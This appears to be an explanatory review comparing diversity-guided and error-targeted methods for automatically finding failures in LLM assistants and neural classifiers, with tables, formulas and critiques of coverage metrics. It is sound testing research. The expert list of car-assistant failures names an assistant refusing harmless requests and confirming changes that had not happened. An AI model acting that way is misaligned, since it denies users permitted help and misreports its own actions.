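| Test | How bad the response is | Distance from archive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.9 |

One test dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C, but no test dominates A, B or D, so these three form the Pareto front. The program ranks the front first and breaks ties in favor of tests whose scores differ most from those of their neighbors.

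With a weighted sum, badness + λ · distance, A scores highest if λ is below 0.875 and D scores highest if λ is above 0.875. B never comes first. All three are on the front, and measuring distance on a different scale would not change the front. *TESTNAV* (2026) reports that when the front was broad, a search guided by it recovered more of the best trade-offs than searches on one combined score.

The front also keeps D, even though its response is nearly acceptable. Some of the program's 20 places therefore go to tests that are merely unusual, which probably explains part of the drop in failures. Using a front also leaves some choices about diversity to the researchers. Sorokin and colleagues had to set the archive threshold, and they chose 0.2 after trying values between 0 and 1.

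A tester who needs a single test from the front faces the trade-off again when choosing it. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) tested agents trained by trial and error, such as a program that parks a car, by searching for situations in which they fail. They archived one test from the front at a time. Choosing the test with the best balance between the two objectives found 7 types of parking failure, while choosing the test most likely to fail found 3 or 4. For a self-driving car, choosing the test most likely to fail did slightly better, finding 6 types against 5 or 5.5.

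### How to count types of failure

Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all the methods and clustered them by the embedding of each request and response together. Each cluster stands for a type of failure, and they chose the number of clusters that best separated the failures.

A method that finds more failures will usually reach more clusters by sheer number. To remove this advantage, they took the smallest number of failures that any method had found in a configuration, drew that many at random from each method's list, and averaged the results of 20 such draws. They then used two measures from *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023). Coverage is the share of clusters with at least one failure in the sample. Normalized entropy measures how evenly the failures spread over the clusters:

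−Σ p · log₂ p / log₂ k

where p is the share of the sample in each cluster and k is the number of clusters. It is 0 if every failure falls in one cluster and 1 if all clusters get equal shares. The table shows three samples of eight failures and four clusters.

| Failures per cluster | Coverage | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 1, 0 | 75% | 0.53 |
| 4, 2, 2, 0 | 75% | 0.75 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 100% | 1.00 |

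In the second row, for example, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2, or 1.5. Dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives 0.75. The first two samples cover the same three clusters, but a person who read the first would mostly see one type of failure.

### Failures lost and coverage gained

The first table gives the average number of failures per two-hour run, calculated from the published results for each language model.

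| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQA | 207 | 115 | 120 | 77 |
| NaviQA-I | 136 | 89 | 91 | 50 |
| NaviQA-II | 196 | 143 | 147 | 125 |
| CarQA-I | 90 | 56 | 50 | 25 |

On these four systems, the diversified versions found between 25 and 45 percent fewer failures than STELLAR. On CarQA-II, Sorokin and colleagues saw no significant difference among the three searches. The diversified versions found 149 and 147 failures there, slightly more than the 144 found by random sampling.

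The second table gives coverage in percent, with normalized entropy (also in percent) in brackets.

| System | STELLAR | STELLAR-D | STELLAR-DS | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQA | 50 (75) | 60 (83) | 58 (83) | 65 (87) |
| NaviQA-I | 75 (88) | 84 (92) | 86 (92) | 82 (92) |
| NaviQA-II | 94 (90) | 98 (93) | 99 (94) | 94 (92) |
| CarQA-I | 47 (80) | 47 (78) | 50 (82) | 54 (84) |
| CarQA-II | 95 (91) | 96 (93) | 96 (93) | 96 (93) |
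| Average | 72 (85) | 77 (88) | 78 (89) | 78 (89) |

STELLAR-D clearly increased coverage on SafeQA and NaviQA-I. On CarQA-I, it found over a third fewer failures than STELLAR and covered no more clusters. On CarQA-II, STELLAR already covered 95 percent of the clusters, which left little room for improvement.

Sorokin and colleagues report no significance tests for coverage, but STELLAR-DS had higher coverage than STELLAR in 17 of the 18 configurations and tied in the other. The difference between the two diversified versions, STELLAR-D and STELLAR-DS, is much less clear. Sorokin and colleagues prefer STELLAR-DS, but it averaged only one point more coverage than STELLAR-D and did worse on SafeQA.

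The paper names a standard measure of effect size, the Vargha–Delaney statistic, which gives the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another, but it prints no values for it. The published spread between runs gives a rough idea of the effect size. On SafeQA with GPT-4o, STELLAR found 216 failures and STELLAR-DS found 114, a gap of more than six standard deviations. On NaviQA-I with the same model, STELLAR found 47 and STELLAR-DS found 42, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper's text describes the differences on SafeQA as not statistically relevant, which is hard to reconcile with the gap for GPT-4o, and its conclusion calls the failure rates of diversified and ordinary search "comparable".

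The number of failures lost in exchange for more coverage varied widely. On NaviQA-I with GPT-4o, STELLAR-DS gained 18 points of coverage but found about 5 fewer failures. On SafeQA with GPT-OSS-120B, it gained 17 points but found 116 fewer failures, a drop of three quarters. An evaluator cannot assume that the trade-off will be the same for another model, even with the same program and settings.

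Random sampling matched STELLAR-DS in average coverage and had higher coverage on SafeQA and CarQA-I. It draws features evenly and doesn't return to areas where it found failures, so the failures it finds are well spread. STELLAR-DS has the clearest advantage over random sampling in navigation, where it found more failures and covered more clusters on both systems.

All the failure counts depend on an automated judge, GPT-4o-mini. On labeled examples, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.79 for SafeQA, 0.71 for NaviQA and 0.96 for CarQA. Some of the navigation failures are probably the judge's mistakes, and if the judge repeats a mistake, clustering can count it as a type of failure.

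### Equal samples and full lists

Samples of equal size show how varied a method's failures are for a given number of failures, but not how many types the method found in total. Suppose one search finds 200 failures, 110 of one type and 10 of each of nine others, while a diversified search finds 80 failures, 10 of each of eight types. Random samples of 20 failures would contain about 6.9 types from the first search and 7.6 from the second. The second would therefore have higher coverage, even though it found eight types in total and the first found ten.

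Something similar may have happened in the new study, because it compares only samples of equal size. For GPT-OSS-120B, random sampling found about 21 failures per run, so STELLAR's 25 percent coverage was measured on samples of at most about 21 of its 155 failures. The other 134 may have covered many more clusters.

The earlier paper does not mention using equal sample sizes, and its coverage figures are much more favorable to STELLAR than the new study's. On SafeQA with GPT-4o, STELLAR and random sampling both covered 93 percent of the clusters in the earlier paper. In the new study, STELLAR covered 58 percent and random sampling covered 76 percent. The earlier paper clustered only the requests, so the change in sample size is not the only possible reason for the difference.

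The earlier paper also sorted NaviQA-II failures by the assistant's answers, and a BMW expert confirmed nine types. In one type, the answer contained technical instructions meant for the software. In another, the request had a garbled word that the assistant mistook for another language. The original STELLAR found failures of all nine types without a diversity objective, so a diversified search of that system could have added only a type that every method had missed.

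### How much of the gain is built in

STELLAR-D and STELLAR-DS reward requests whose embeddings lie far apart, and the clusters used to measure coverage also depend partly on embeddings of the requests. Part of the gain in coverage may come from this overlap. For example, if an assistant refuses to "kill the fan" and also refuses to find "a killer burger", the same safety filter may cause both failures, but their different subjects could put them in different clusters. The overlap is only partial because the clusters also use the responses, which the search does not try to vary. Clustering only the responses, or descriptions of the errors, and recalculating coverage for each method would show how much of the gain remains.

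Bartlett and colleagues avoided this overlap. Their search rewarded variety in the starting conditions, such as the positions of parked cars, but they counted types of failure by clustering the car's paths. Their search found fewer parking failures than a search for failures alone (10 against 14.5) but more types (7 against 5). For the self-driving car, it found 5.5 types against 3. On a third task, a walking robot, each search found only one type. These are medians over 50 runs, and the differences on the first two tasks were statistically significant. *DreamTest* (2026) also counts types by clustering what the tested agent did. This is better evidence that a diversity objective can find more kinds of behavior, though the tested agents were not language models.

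Clustering by behavior can also give a very different measure of diversity from clustering by input. Biagiola and Tonella describe a search that made a driving agent fail on 42 tracks on average. The tracks were spread almost evenly across clusters, with a normalized entropy of 98 percent, but the entropy of the car's paths was only 13 percent.

Clusters are also an imperfect stand-in for causes. Sorokin and colleagues showed a BMW expert the clusters of CarQA-II failures with GPT-5, this time including a written summary of each failure. The expert merged related clusters into six types:

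- ignoring part of a request
- leaving a device off when the request did not clearly specify "on" or "off"
- asking needless questions
- changing settings that the user had not mentioned
- confirming changes that had not happened
- refusing harmless requests

There can therefore be more clusters than failure types that an expert would recognize, and a method could raise its coverage by reaching two clusters with the same cause. Sorokin and colleagues do not report how many of the six types each method found.

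Even the expert's failure types can be hard to tell apart. The printed examples of an unrequested change and a false confirmation contain the same response, word for word, but the request in the second example continues with a complaint about open windows and blaring headlights. If both examples come from the same test, the user did mention the windows and lights, so the first example isn't an unrequested change.

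### Which count to use

Ten reports of ten different problems would be more useful to a developer deciding what to repair than a hundred reports that the assistant ignored the second half of a request. Coverage in an equal sample therefore suits a team that can read only a fixed number of failures. A team that has already identified a problem may prefer the raw count, because it needs many examples to find the exact trigger, train the model on corrected responses and check that the repair works for different wordings.

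If automatic sorting makes it practical to examine every failure, the number of types in the full list matters more than the number covered in samples of equal size. Testing time also matters. At the average SafeQA rates, random sampling would need a little over three hours to find the 120 failures that STELLAR-DS found in two. The extra time may be worthwhile for a team that can spare it, since the random failures covered more clusters in equal-sized samples.

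These counts don't measure severity. In the earlier navigation study, the expert rated five of the nine types as high, three as medium and one, repeating the request without searching, as low. Coverage rises by the same amount whichever type a method adds, so a team responsible for safety should also check which types are missing.

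## The dispute in software testing over whether varied inputs find more faults

The archive and distance reward in Sorokin and colleagues' search come from software testing, where researchers disagree about whether varied inputs find more faults. They distinguish a failure, a wrong output, from a fault, the defect that causes it. Suppose a shop's program waives postage on orders above 50 euros instead of above 100. Every order between 50 and 100 euros produces a failure, and all these failures come from the same fault. A fault therefore corresponds to a failure type.

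The failing orders also lie next to one another. If an order of 20 euros passed, an order of 21 euros will probably pass too, and if an order of 70 euros failed, an order of 71 euros will probably fail for the same reason. In both cases, a distant order is a better next test. Adaptive random testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen and others proposed in 2004, relies on this. It draws several random candidates and runs the one farthest from the inputs it has already run.

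The method had critics even when it was used to test ordinary programs. In 2011 Andrea Arcuri and Lionel Briand questioned in a paper's title whether the method's effectiveness was an illusion. One problem is the amount of computation, since comparing each of 1,000 tests with all the earlier ones takes about 500,000 distance calculations. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) point out in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* that this matters less for language models, because running a query takes much longer than calculating a distance. Briand later co-wrote two of the main papers in favor of using diverse inputs to test neural networks.

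### Counting faults in image classifiers

The first of these papers had to define a fault, because a neural network has no faulty line of code to identify. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, collected all the images a classifier got wrong. They described each image by 512 features from VGG-16, a network trained to recognize objects, along with its correct and predicted classes. They grouped the images with a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions, and counted each cluster as one fault. The six combinations of dataset and classifier had between 85 and 187 faults each.

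The algorithm does not assign isolated errors to any cluster, and the researchers discarded them. Finding a rare failure unlike any other therefore does not count in a selection rule's favor.

To check the clusters, they retrained two classifiers on the original data plus 85 percent of one cluster, then tested them on the rest of that cluster. The classifiers got 67 and 69 percent of these images right on average, compared with 28 and 30 percent of the images in other clusters. This supports the idea that the errors in a cluster share a cause. But training on similar, correctly labeled images would probably fix many of these errors even if their causes differed.

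They measured the variety of a set of images by its geometric diversity, which is the squared volume that the images' feature lists span. The determinant rule uses the same measure but adds a usefulness score. They drew 60 random sets at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000 images. The rank correlation between a set's diversity and the number of faults it revealed was roughly 0.25 to 0.39. A correlation of 0.3 means diversity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the ranking by faults. Neuron coverage, which measures how much of the network's internal activity a test exercises, did not correlate consistently with faults.

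The same VGG-16 features determined both the diversity of a set and the clusters, so this overlap could account for part of the correlation. To check, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered all the test images for two classifiers, including those classified correctly, and counted how many of these groups each random set covered. Of eight correlations between groups covered and faults found, seven were indistinguishable from zero and one was negative. This makes it less likely that the shared features contributed to the earlier correlation, but it also means that covering more kinds of image did not by itself reveal more faults.

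### Adding uncertainty to diversity

A random set reveals few faults, however varied it is, because the classifier gets most of the images right. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, therefore combined geometric diversity with the classifier's uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by the Gini score,

1 − Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class i. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.18, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.5. An evolutionary search looks for sets with high average uncertainty and high diversity. From the resulting Pareto front, it returns the set closest to an ideal point that combines the highest value found for each objective.

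DeepGD has no λ, but the distance to the ideal point still depends on the scales of the diversity and Gini scores. In a printed example, the diversity scores of two sets of four images differ by about 5, while Gini scores always lie between 0 and 1. Unless the program rescales the scores first, diversity could dominate the final choice.

A test set's fault detection rate is the number of faults it reveals divided by the largest number that a set of its size could reveal. For example, 100 images can reveal at most 100 of a classifier's 187 faults, so finding 59 gives a rate of 59 percent. The table shows average rates over the six combinations, calculated from the published results.

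| Selection rule | 100 images (%) | 300 images (%) | 500 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 21 | 31 |
| Highest Gini score | 42 | 54 | 68 |
| Lowest top probability | 44 | 56 | 70 |
| DeepGD | 47 | 58 | 72 |

Most of the gain over random selection comes from selecting images by uncertainty. Adding diversity to the Gini score raises the rate by a further 4 to 5 points. The third rule, which picks images whose most likely class has a low probability, comes within about 3 points of DeepGD without a diversity term. A better usefulness score can therefore provide part of the gain that diversity adds.

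### The case for aiming at errors

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, argue that diversity is the wrong idea to borrow from software testing. Ordinary programs have many branches and complicated data structures, so a tester who doesn't know where a bug lies has reason to try a wide variety of inputs. Testers who know what kind of bug they are looking for choose inputs likely to trigger it. For example, to find errors that arise when two parts of a program use the same data at once, they favor inputs that run those parts together. A classifier, by contrast, performs only a few kinds of numerical operation and has one job. Its errors can be described exactly as cases where some wrong class scores higher than the right one.

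Under this description, testers can score an image's usefulness by its margin, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. If the right class scores 6.0 and the highest wrong class scores 5.5, the margin is −0.5. If the highest wrong class scores only 2.0, the margin is −4, and the image is much further from an error. On this view, a tester who accepts a lower margin to get more variety is choosing images that are less likely to fail. Well-known attacks on classifiers, which add noise too faint for people to see, are special cases of the directed approach.

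Wang and colleagues altered test images without changing their meaning, using either faint noise or changes such as rotation and blur. In each of five rounds, a rule picked the most promising version of each image as the starting point for the next. One classifier's accuracy was 68 percent at the start. After three rounds of rotation, blur and similar changes, it was 0.05 percent on images chosen by margin and 0.92 percent on images chosen by a diversity measure, which favors versions that change the network's internal activity most.

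The gap was much larger with faint noise, where the best directed rules were close to ten times as effective as the diversity measures after three rounds. The diversity measures' rankings of the noisy versions were almost unrelated to rankings by the classifier's loss, a standard measure of how wrong its output is. The agreement between the two scored between 0.54 and 0.58, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and random ones about 0.52.

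These experiments show that the diversity measures predict errors poorly under faint noise. They are weaker evidence about the variety of an evaluation set, because each rule chose among altered versions of one image at a time, without comparing the versions chosen for different images. Wang and colleagues also counted errors rather than their distinct causes. With rotation and blur, both rules produced errors on more than 99 percent of the images by the third round, but those errors could have had a few causes or many.

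The argument is also harder to apply to chatbots. An open-ended request has no fixed list of wrong answers whose scores an evaluator could compare with the right answer's score. Evaluators therefore have to rely on predicted failure or disagreement, which are much less exact than a margin.

Wang and colleagues accept that diversity can be useful for other goals. If all the test images showed people from one group, the test would miss errors on other groups. They also limit their claim to classifiers and suggest that diversity may suit systems that combine neural networks with ordinary software, which include chatbots that call other programs.

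### Total errors and distinct faults

The two sides disagree more about what to count than about the facts. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between a test set's diversity and the share of its images that the classifier got wrong. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' claim, but Aghababaeyan and colleagues concluded that the error rate was a misleading measure. An illustration in *DeepGD* compares ten images that produce seven errors, several of them nearly the same, with ten that produce four errors, each from a different fault. The first set is better for finding many errors, but the second is more useful for learning what to repair.

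Some researchers who target likely errors now also consider how varied the faults they find are. In *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*, Rahman and Eisty (2025) rank altered inputs by how sensitive a stand-in model is to them, and ask separately what range of faults the tests find.

Counting faults doesn't settle the dispute in favor of diversity, because a rule aimed at errors may also find more faults. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, compared 15 selection rules on images, film reviews and Android apps, using 13 models and budgets of 50 to 200 inputs. Some pools contained only ordinary test data. In others, half the inputs were corrupted, deliberately misleading, newer, taken from another source, or sampled with an unusual mix of classes.

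They also counted clusters of errors as faults and checked a few of the clusters by retraining. The table covers the 22 settings in which a model sorts inputs into classes. The figures for geometric diversity and random selection are recalculated from the published results to cover the same settings as the other two rules. The last column shows how far, in percentage points, accuracy on the selected inputs was from accuracy on the full pool.

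| Selection rule | Errors found | Clusters found | Error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise (DSA) | 105.1 | 10.2 | 73.1 |
| Highest Gini score | 59.1 | 6.9 | 35.9 |
| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Random | 15.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) compares the network's internal activity on an input with its activity on training examples of the same class and of other classes. It favors inputs near the boundary between classes. It found the most errors and the most clusters, but an outside evaluator cannot use it without access to the network and its training data.

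Geometric diversity found no more clusters than random selection. The earlier correlation was weak and came from comparing random sets with one another, so it did not show the effect of deliberately choosing a very diverse set. Geometric diversity estimated accuracy almost as well as random selection. Retraining on the inputs it selected raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average, while retraining on inputs selected by DSA lowered it by 0.3.

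The rules ranked in much the same order under all five kinds of changed data, but the type of task made a difference. For predicting a car's steering angle, neuron coverage found 11.9 clusters on average, against 7.5 for random selection. Both Aghababaeyan's group and Wang's had found neuron coverage a poor guide for classifiers.

The film reviews also depart from the overall averages. The next table averages the published results for four models on unaltered reviews.

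| Selection rule | Errors found | Clusters found |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise (DSA) | 120.5 | 2.2 |
| Highest Gini score | 63.6 | 2.7 |
| Geometric diversity | 22.1 | 3.3 |
| Random | 20.4 | 3.4 |
| Uncertain and random inputs combined (DAT) | 33.1 | 6.9 |

Here the rule that found the most errors reached the fewest clusters. Random selection found a sixth as many errors but reached more clusters, and geometric diversity did no better than random. The best rule, DAT, picks reviews the model is uncertain about from those that resemble the training data, and picks at random from the rest.

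The cluster counts contain some mistakes. In one Android setting, several rules have more clusters than errors, which is impossible. Two settings with altered film reviews have identical counts for all 15 rules. Without these three settings, the four rules' averages stay in the same order, except for a near-tie between diversity and random selection. None of the three settings is in the film-review table.

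### How much the distance measure matters for language models

Yoon and colleagues applied adaptive random testing to 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with blanks for a user's text. They ran the templates on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with tasks ranging from arithmetic to sorting product reviews.

They compared several distance measures. Normalized compression distance relies on the fact that a file-compression program saves space on repeated material. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) that of x and y together, the distance is

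(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

If two texts each compress to 100 bytes, the distance between them is 0.10 when the pair compresses to 110 bytes and 0.95 when it compresses to 195. Another measure was the cosine distance between embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a model that represents the meaning of sentences.

The score, called APFD, is higher when failures appear earlier in the test order. Suppose two of ten inputs fail. The score is 90 if they come first and second, and 50 if they come fifth and sixth. Random orders average about 50.

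Compression distance raised the average from 49.9 to 53.5, a statistically significant relative gain of about 7 percent. Sentence-BERT distance gave no significant improvement overall. Results varied widely between tasks, and compression distance did worse than random selection on 17 of the 46.

| Task | Compression distance | Sentence-BERT distance | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 82.6 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
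| Completing brackets | 71.3 | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Counting objects | 60.3 | 26.1 | 50.6 |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries | 51.9 | 66.6 | 50.1 |
| Rating product reviews | 45.9 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| Ordering three objects by deduction | 35.6 | 45.5 | 49.9 |

Yoon and colleagues suggest that embeddings poorly represent some of these inputs, such as strings of brackets. In a counting problem, an embedding may capture whether the objects are fruit or furniture, while the difficulty depends more on how many there are. Compression distance is sensitive to length and repetition, so it may match the difficulty better. For encyclopedia entries, the subject matters more, and embeddings do well.

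No diversity measure is best for every kind of data. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tried a version of compression distance on images and dropped it, because its average score stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913 whether the images came from one class or ten.

Yoon and colleagues counted failures, not faults, so their results don't show whether the failures had different causes. They also tried measuring distance only from inputs the model had passed, which lets the search stay near known failures. This raised the average score for every distance measure, though by only about 1 percent for compression distance. Lee and colleagues' penalty does the reverse by pushing the search away only from known failures.

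Yoon and colleagues made this choice because several similar failures can help a developer see a pattern. In two of their examples, the model classified a company as a building because the text mentioned locations, and one change to the instruction might fix both errors.

### Finding a kind of fault that nobody expected

In *FAULTLENS*, Liu, Lyu and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when the next fault is of a different kind from all the known ones. They took 20 short, model-written programs that decide which database indexes to switch on over 60 rounds, and deliberately introduced faults such as acting a few rounds late or using the wrong threshold. They ran every altered program on a full set of 1,620 or 2,700 test inputs, so they knew which inputs revealed which faults.

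They combined two rankings of the inputs into a hybrid that takes an input from each in turn. In the fault-based ranking, the next input is always the one that reveals the most known faults that earlier inputs missed. The diversity ranking does not use the faults and is ordered to cover as many kinds of input, threshold cases and periods of time as possible.

Three of the 20 original programs failed basic checks, so the researchers left them out. In the first experiment, they built the rankings from ten programs and tested them on the other seven, which contained 582 faults of the same kinds. The table gives the percentage of these faults that each method revealed. The second column shows a top-K rule, which picks the inputs that individually reveal the most known faults, even if they reveal the same ones.

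| Number of inputs | Top-K | Fault-based | Hybrid | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.2 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 59.9 |
| 8 | 66.5 | 96.4 | 91.9 | 76.9 |
| 16 | 77.7 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 89.2 |
| 32 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 95.6 |

The top-K rule did worse than random selection at every budget in the table because its picks kept revealing the same faults. The fault-based ranking avoided this by tracking which known faults its earlier picks had revealed, without measuring distance between inputs. Selecting for diversity lowered the result by almost 9 points with four inputs and raised it by less than 1 point with 32.

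In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues removed one family of faults before building the rankings, then tested how well the rankings revealed that family in the other programs. With 32 inputs, the fault-based ranking revealed an average of 84.6 percent of the removed faults, and the hybrid revealed 94.9 percent. The hybrid did at least as well on each of the 11 families, and some of its largest gains were on faults in thresholds and timing. However, it revealed only 68.8 percent of the faults that shifted a program's schedule.

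The paper gives no result for random selection in this second experiment. Random selection doesn't use known faults, so removing a family of them cannot make it worse. It revealed 95.6 percent of all faults in the first experiment and may have come close to the hybrid in the second. The gain of 10.3 points therefore shows that diversity corrects a ranking tied too closely to known faults, but not that diversity finds more faults than random selection.

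The programs were also short, and the faults were artificial. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the families may favor the kinds of input they designed. For example, they grouped inputs by threshold and time, and many of the faults concerned thresholds and time.

### Checking the distance before relying on it

That match may explain much of the hybrid's success. Spreading prompts out can reveal new types of failure only if prompts that fail for different reasons tend to lie far apart. An evaluator can check this on failures that people have already sorted by cause. For example, twenty failures, five from each of four causes, form 40 same-cause pairs and 150 different-cause pairs. If the distance measure reflects the causes, a same-cause pair should usually be closer together than a different-cause pair. If it is closer only about half the time, a similarity penalty will vary the wording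 or topics without making new causes more likely.

The check needs no new queries, so an evaluator can use it to compare several embedding models and simpler measures such as length. But it covers only known causes, and a measure that separates those may still miss undiscovered ones.

The benefit of choosing prompts by distance also depends on how complete the list of known faults is. If an evaluator trusts the list and can run only a few prompts, it makes sense to test for known types first. The list is less reliable for a new model or a new use, so there is more reason to reserve part of the test set for unfamiliar prompts. Some of those prompts should be random, since random selection often did as well as a distance measure and doesn't depend on which differences the measure can detect.

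## Selecting by type of failure instead of by prompt similarity

Distance between prompts stands in for something that evaluators can often observe. Once a model has answered some prompts, they can sort its failures by type and decide which types need more examples. Huang and colleagues, who built the search program ProbeLLM, give a set of failures the value

Σ min(nₖ, m)

where the sum runs over the types, nₖ is the number of failures of type k, and m is a cap on how many of them count. With a cap of 3, ten failures of one type earn 3 points, while ten failures split 3, 3, 3 and 1 over four types earn 10.

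| Cap | Ten failures of one type | Split 3, 3, 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The cap, m, limits how many failures of each type count toward the score. At m = 3, the first three date failures count equally and any others add nothing. A developer who needs about three examples to recognize a problem can set the cap without knowing about the scale of the scores or the embedding model, whereas setting λ requires knowing about both. The cap's effect does depend on how finely someone sorts the failures. If swapped days and forgotten leap years become separate types, date failures can add 6 points instead of 3.

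When the types are known, greedy selection is enough to reach the highest possible value, because any failure whose type is below its cap adds one point and no choice can add more.

Text summarization has softer versions of this rule. *Learning Mixtures of Submodular Shells with Application to Document Summarization* (2012) raises each cluster's total to a power between 0 and 1. Lin and Bilmes's square root is one case. With the square root, ten failures of one type score 3.2 points and the split set scores 6.2. An eleventh date failure would still add a little.

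### How ProbeLLM searches

ProbeLLM writes its own questions, starting from an existing benchmark:

1. It puts benchmark questions to the tested model until it has some failures to build on.
2. It chooses between a "Macro" step, which looks for failures on new topics, and a "Micro" step, which looks for more failures like a known one. It also chooses an earlier question to build on.
3. In a Macro step, it clusters the embeddings of the questions asked so far and shows a central question from each cluster to a second model, which writes a question on a different topic. In a Micro step, the second model changes details of the chosen question, such as a name.
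4. The second model establishes the right answer, using web search or running code where needed. The tested model then answers, and a judge model compares the two answers.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat 100 times for each benchmark. To choose between options in step 2, the program picks the highest value of

failure rate + β · √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of steps so far, n is the number spent on that option, and β sets how much neglected options count. Suppose 16 Micro steps have produced 12 failures, 4 Macro steps have produced 2, and β is 1. Micro scores 0.75 + 0.43 = 1.18 and Macro scores 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37, so a Macro step comes next.

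This rule omits the cap, so the fiftieth failure of a type raises an option's score as much as the first. Huang and colleagues consider their objective hard to optimize directly and use it only as a guide. The search moves toward new types mainly because of the Macro step, which compares prompt embeddings. ProbeLLM therefore still relies on prompt similarity to find types, and sorts the failures only after the search.

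The program embeds each question together with GPT-5.2's description of the error, then groups the failures with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that leaves isolated points ungrouped. For each group, a model reads a few typical failures, some failures from the edge of the group, and similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, then writes a description of the failure type. The correct answers help keep the description from being too broad.

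### How many types it found

Huang and colleagues compared the groups of failures from ProbeLLM with those from the original benchmarks. The numbers of grouped failures below are calculated from the published average group sizes.

| Tested model | Benchmark groups | Failures in them | ProbeLLM groups | Failures in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 121 | 10 | 108 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 241 | 19 | 239 |
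| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 228 | 11 | 149 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 150 | 18 | 191 |

For Llama, ProbeLLM's failures formed 19 groups, while almost the same number of failures from the benchmarks formed 4. If every group has at least three members, a cap of 3 per group would give ProbeLLM 57 points and the benchmarks 12. ProbeLLM's search cost less than $0.10 per test, so 500 tests of one model cost less than $50.

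Some of the extra groups may reflect new topics rather than new mistakes, because the Macro step asks for new topics and the embedding includes the question. One group for GPT-5.2 centers on hyperfine splitting in spectroscopy, which is a topic, not a kind of error. Sorokin and colleagues' clusters overlapped with their search in a similar way. Huang and colleagues don't report a search with only Micro steps, which would have shown how much the Macro step adds.

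The number of groups also depends on the number of failures, because fewer failures tend to form fewer dense groups. In a comparison of OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 had 16 groups and GPT-5.2 had 5, but out of 400 tests each, GPT-3.5 failed about 300 (75 percent) and GPT-5.2 about 116 (29 percent). In two separate runs, one with questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one with questions written by Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2 had 10 groups each time.

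Huang and colleagues give figures for five models, in which 32 to 51 percent of failures stayed ungrouped. A failure type that appears only once therefore adds nothing to the score in practice, although the formula would give it a point. Micro steps can help by testing whether variants of an isolated failing prompt also fail.

### Quotas based on earlier models

An evaluator can use results from earlier models to avoid rediscovering the types of failure for each new one. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) collected results for 18 models on 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. It described each task mainly by which models passed and failed it, and gave the meaning of the task's text a weight of only 0.1. Grouping the tasks by these descriptions produced 25 groups, most of which contained tasks from more than one benchmark.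 This method left 3 percent of the tasks ungrouped, compared with 45 percent when grouping by text alone.

Saban built the groups without the model under test. To test a new model, Saban aims to take at least three tasks from each group and distributes the rest of the budget by group size. The table uses Kendall's τ to show how well each selection rule recovered the order of a model's weaknesses across the groups. A τ of 1 means the order is correct, and a random order gives about 0.

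| Selection rule | 10 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Spread over benchmarks | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Most uncertain | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Quota per group | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The quota did best with 10 and 50 tasks, but other rules did better with larger budgets. The quota had an advantage because the measure uses the same groups. Filling 25 groups with three tasks each would need 75 tasks, so a budget of 50 could not have filled every group's quota.

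Two tasks that the same models fail may just be equally hard, with different causes of failure. Some failures may also be scoring errors. All four leading models failed 453 of 500 basic Python problems and 356 of 500 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Models of this strength normally do well on both, so faulty scoring probably caused many of these failures. A quota would then reserve places for types of failure that come only from scoring errors.

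### Choosing error types for training and grading

Two other methods select by error type, though neither builds a benchmark. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) groups a model's failures and trains a policy to choose which groups to use for retraining. The policy takes inputs that include each group's size, difficulty and novelty. Its reward rises when retraining makes the model more robust and falls when the model forgets earlier skills or needs more data.

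On SNLI, a test of logical inference, the full method reached 92.6 percent accuracy. Selecting individual failures without grouping them gave 90.9 percent, and choosing groups at random gave 89.7 percent. Sorting failures into types therefore helped only when the types were also chosen well. Using the same cap for every type may waste places on unimportant failures, so an evaluator could set higher caps for serious ones.

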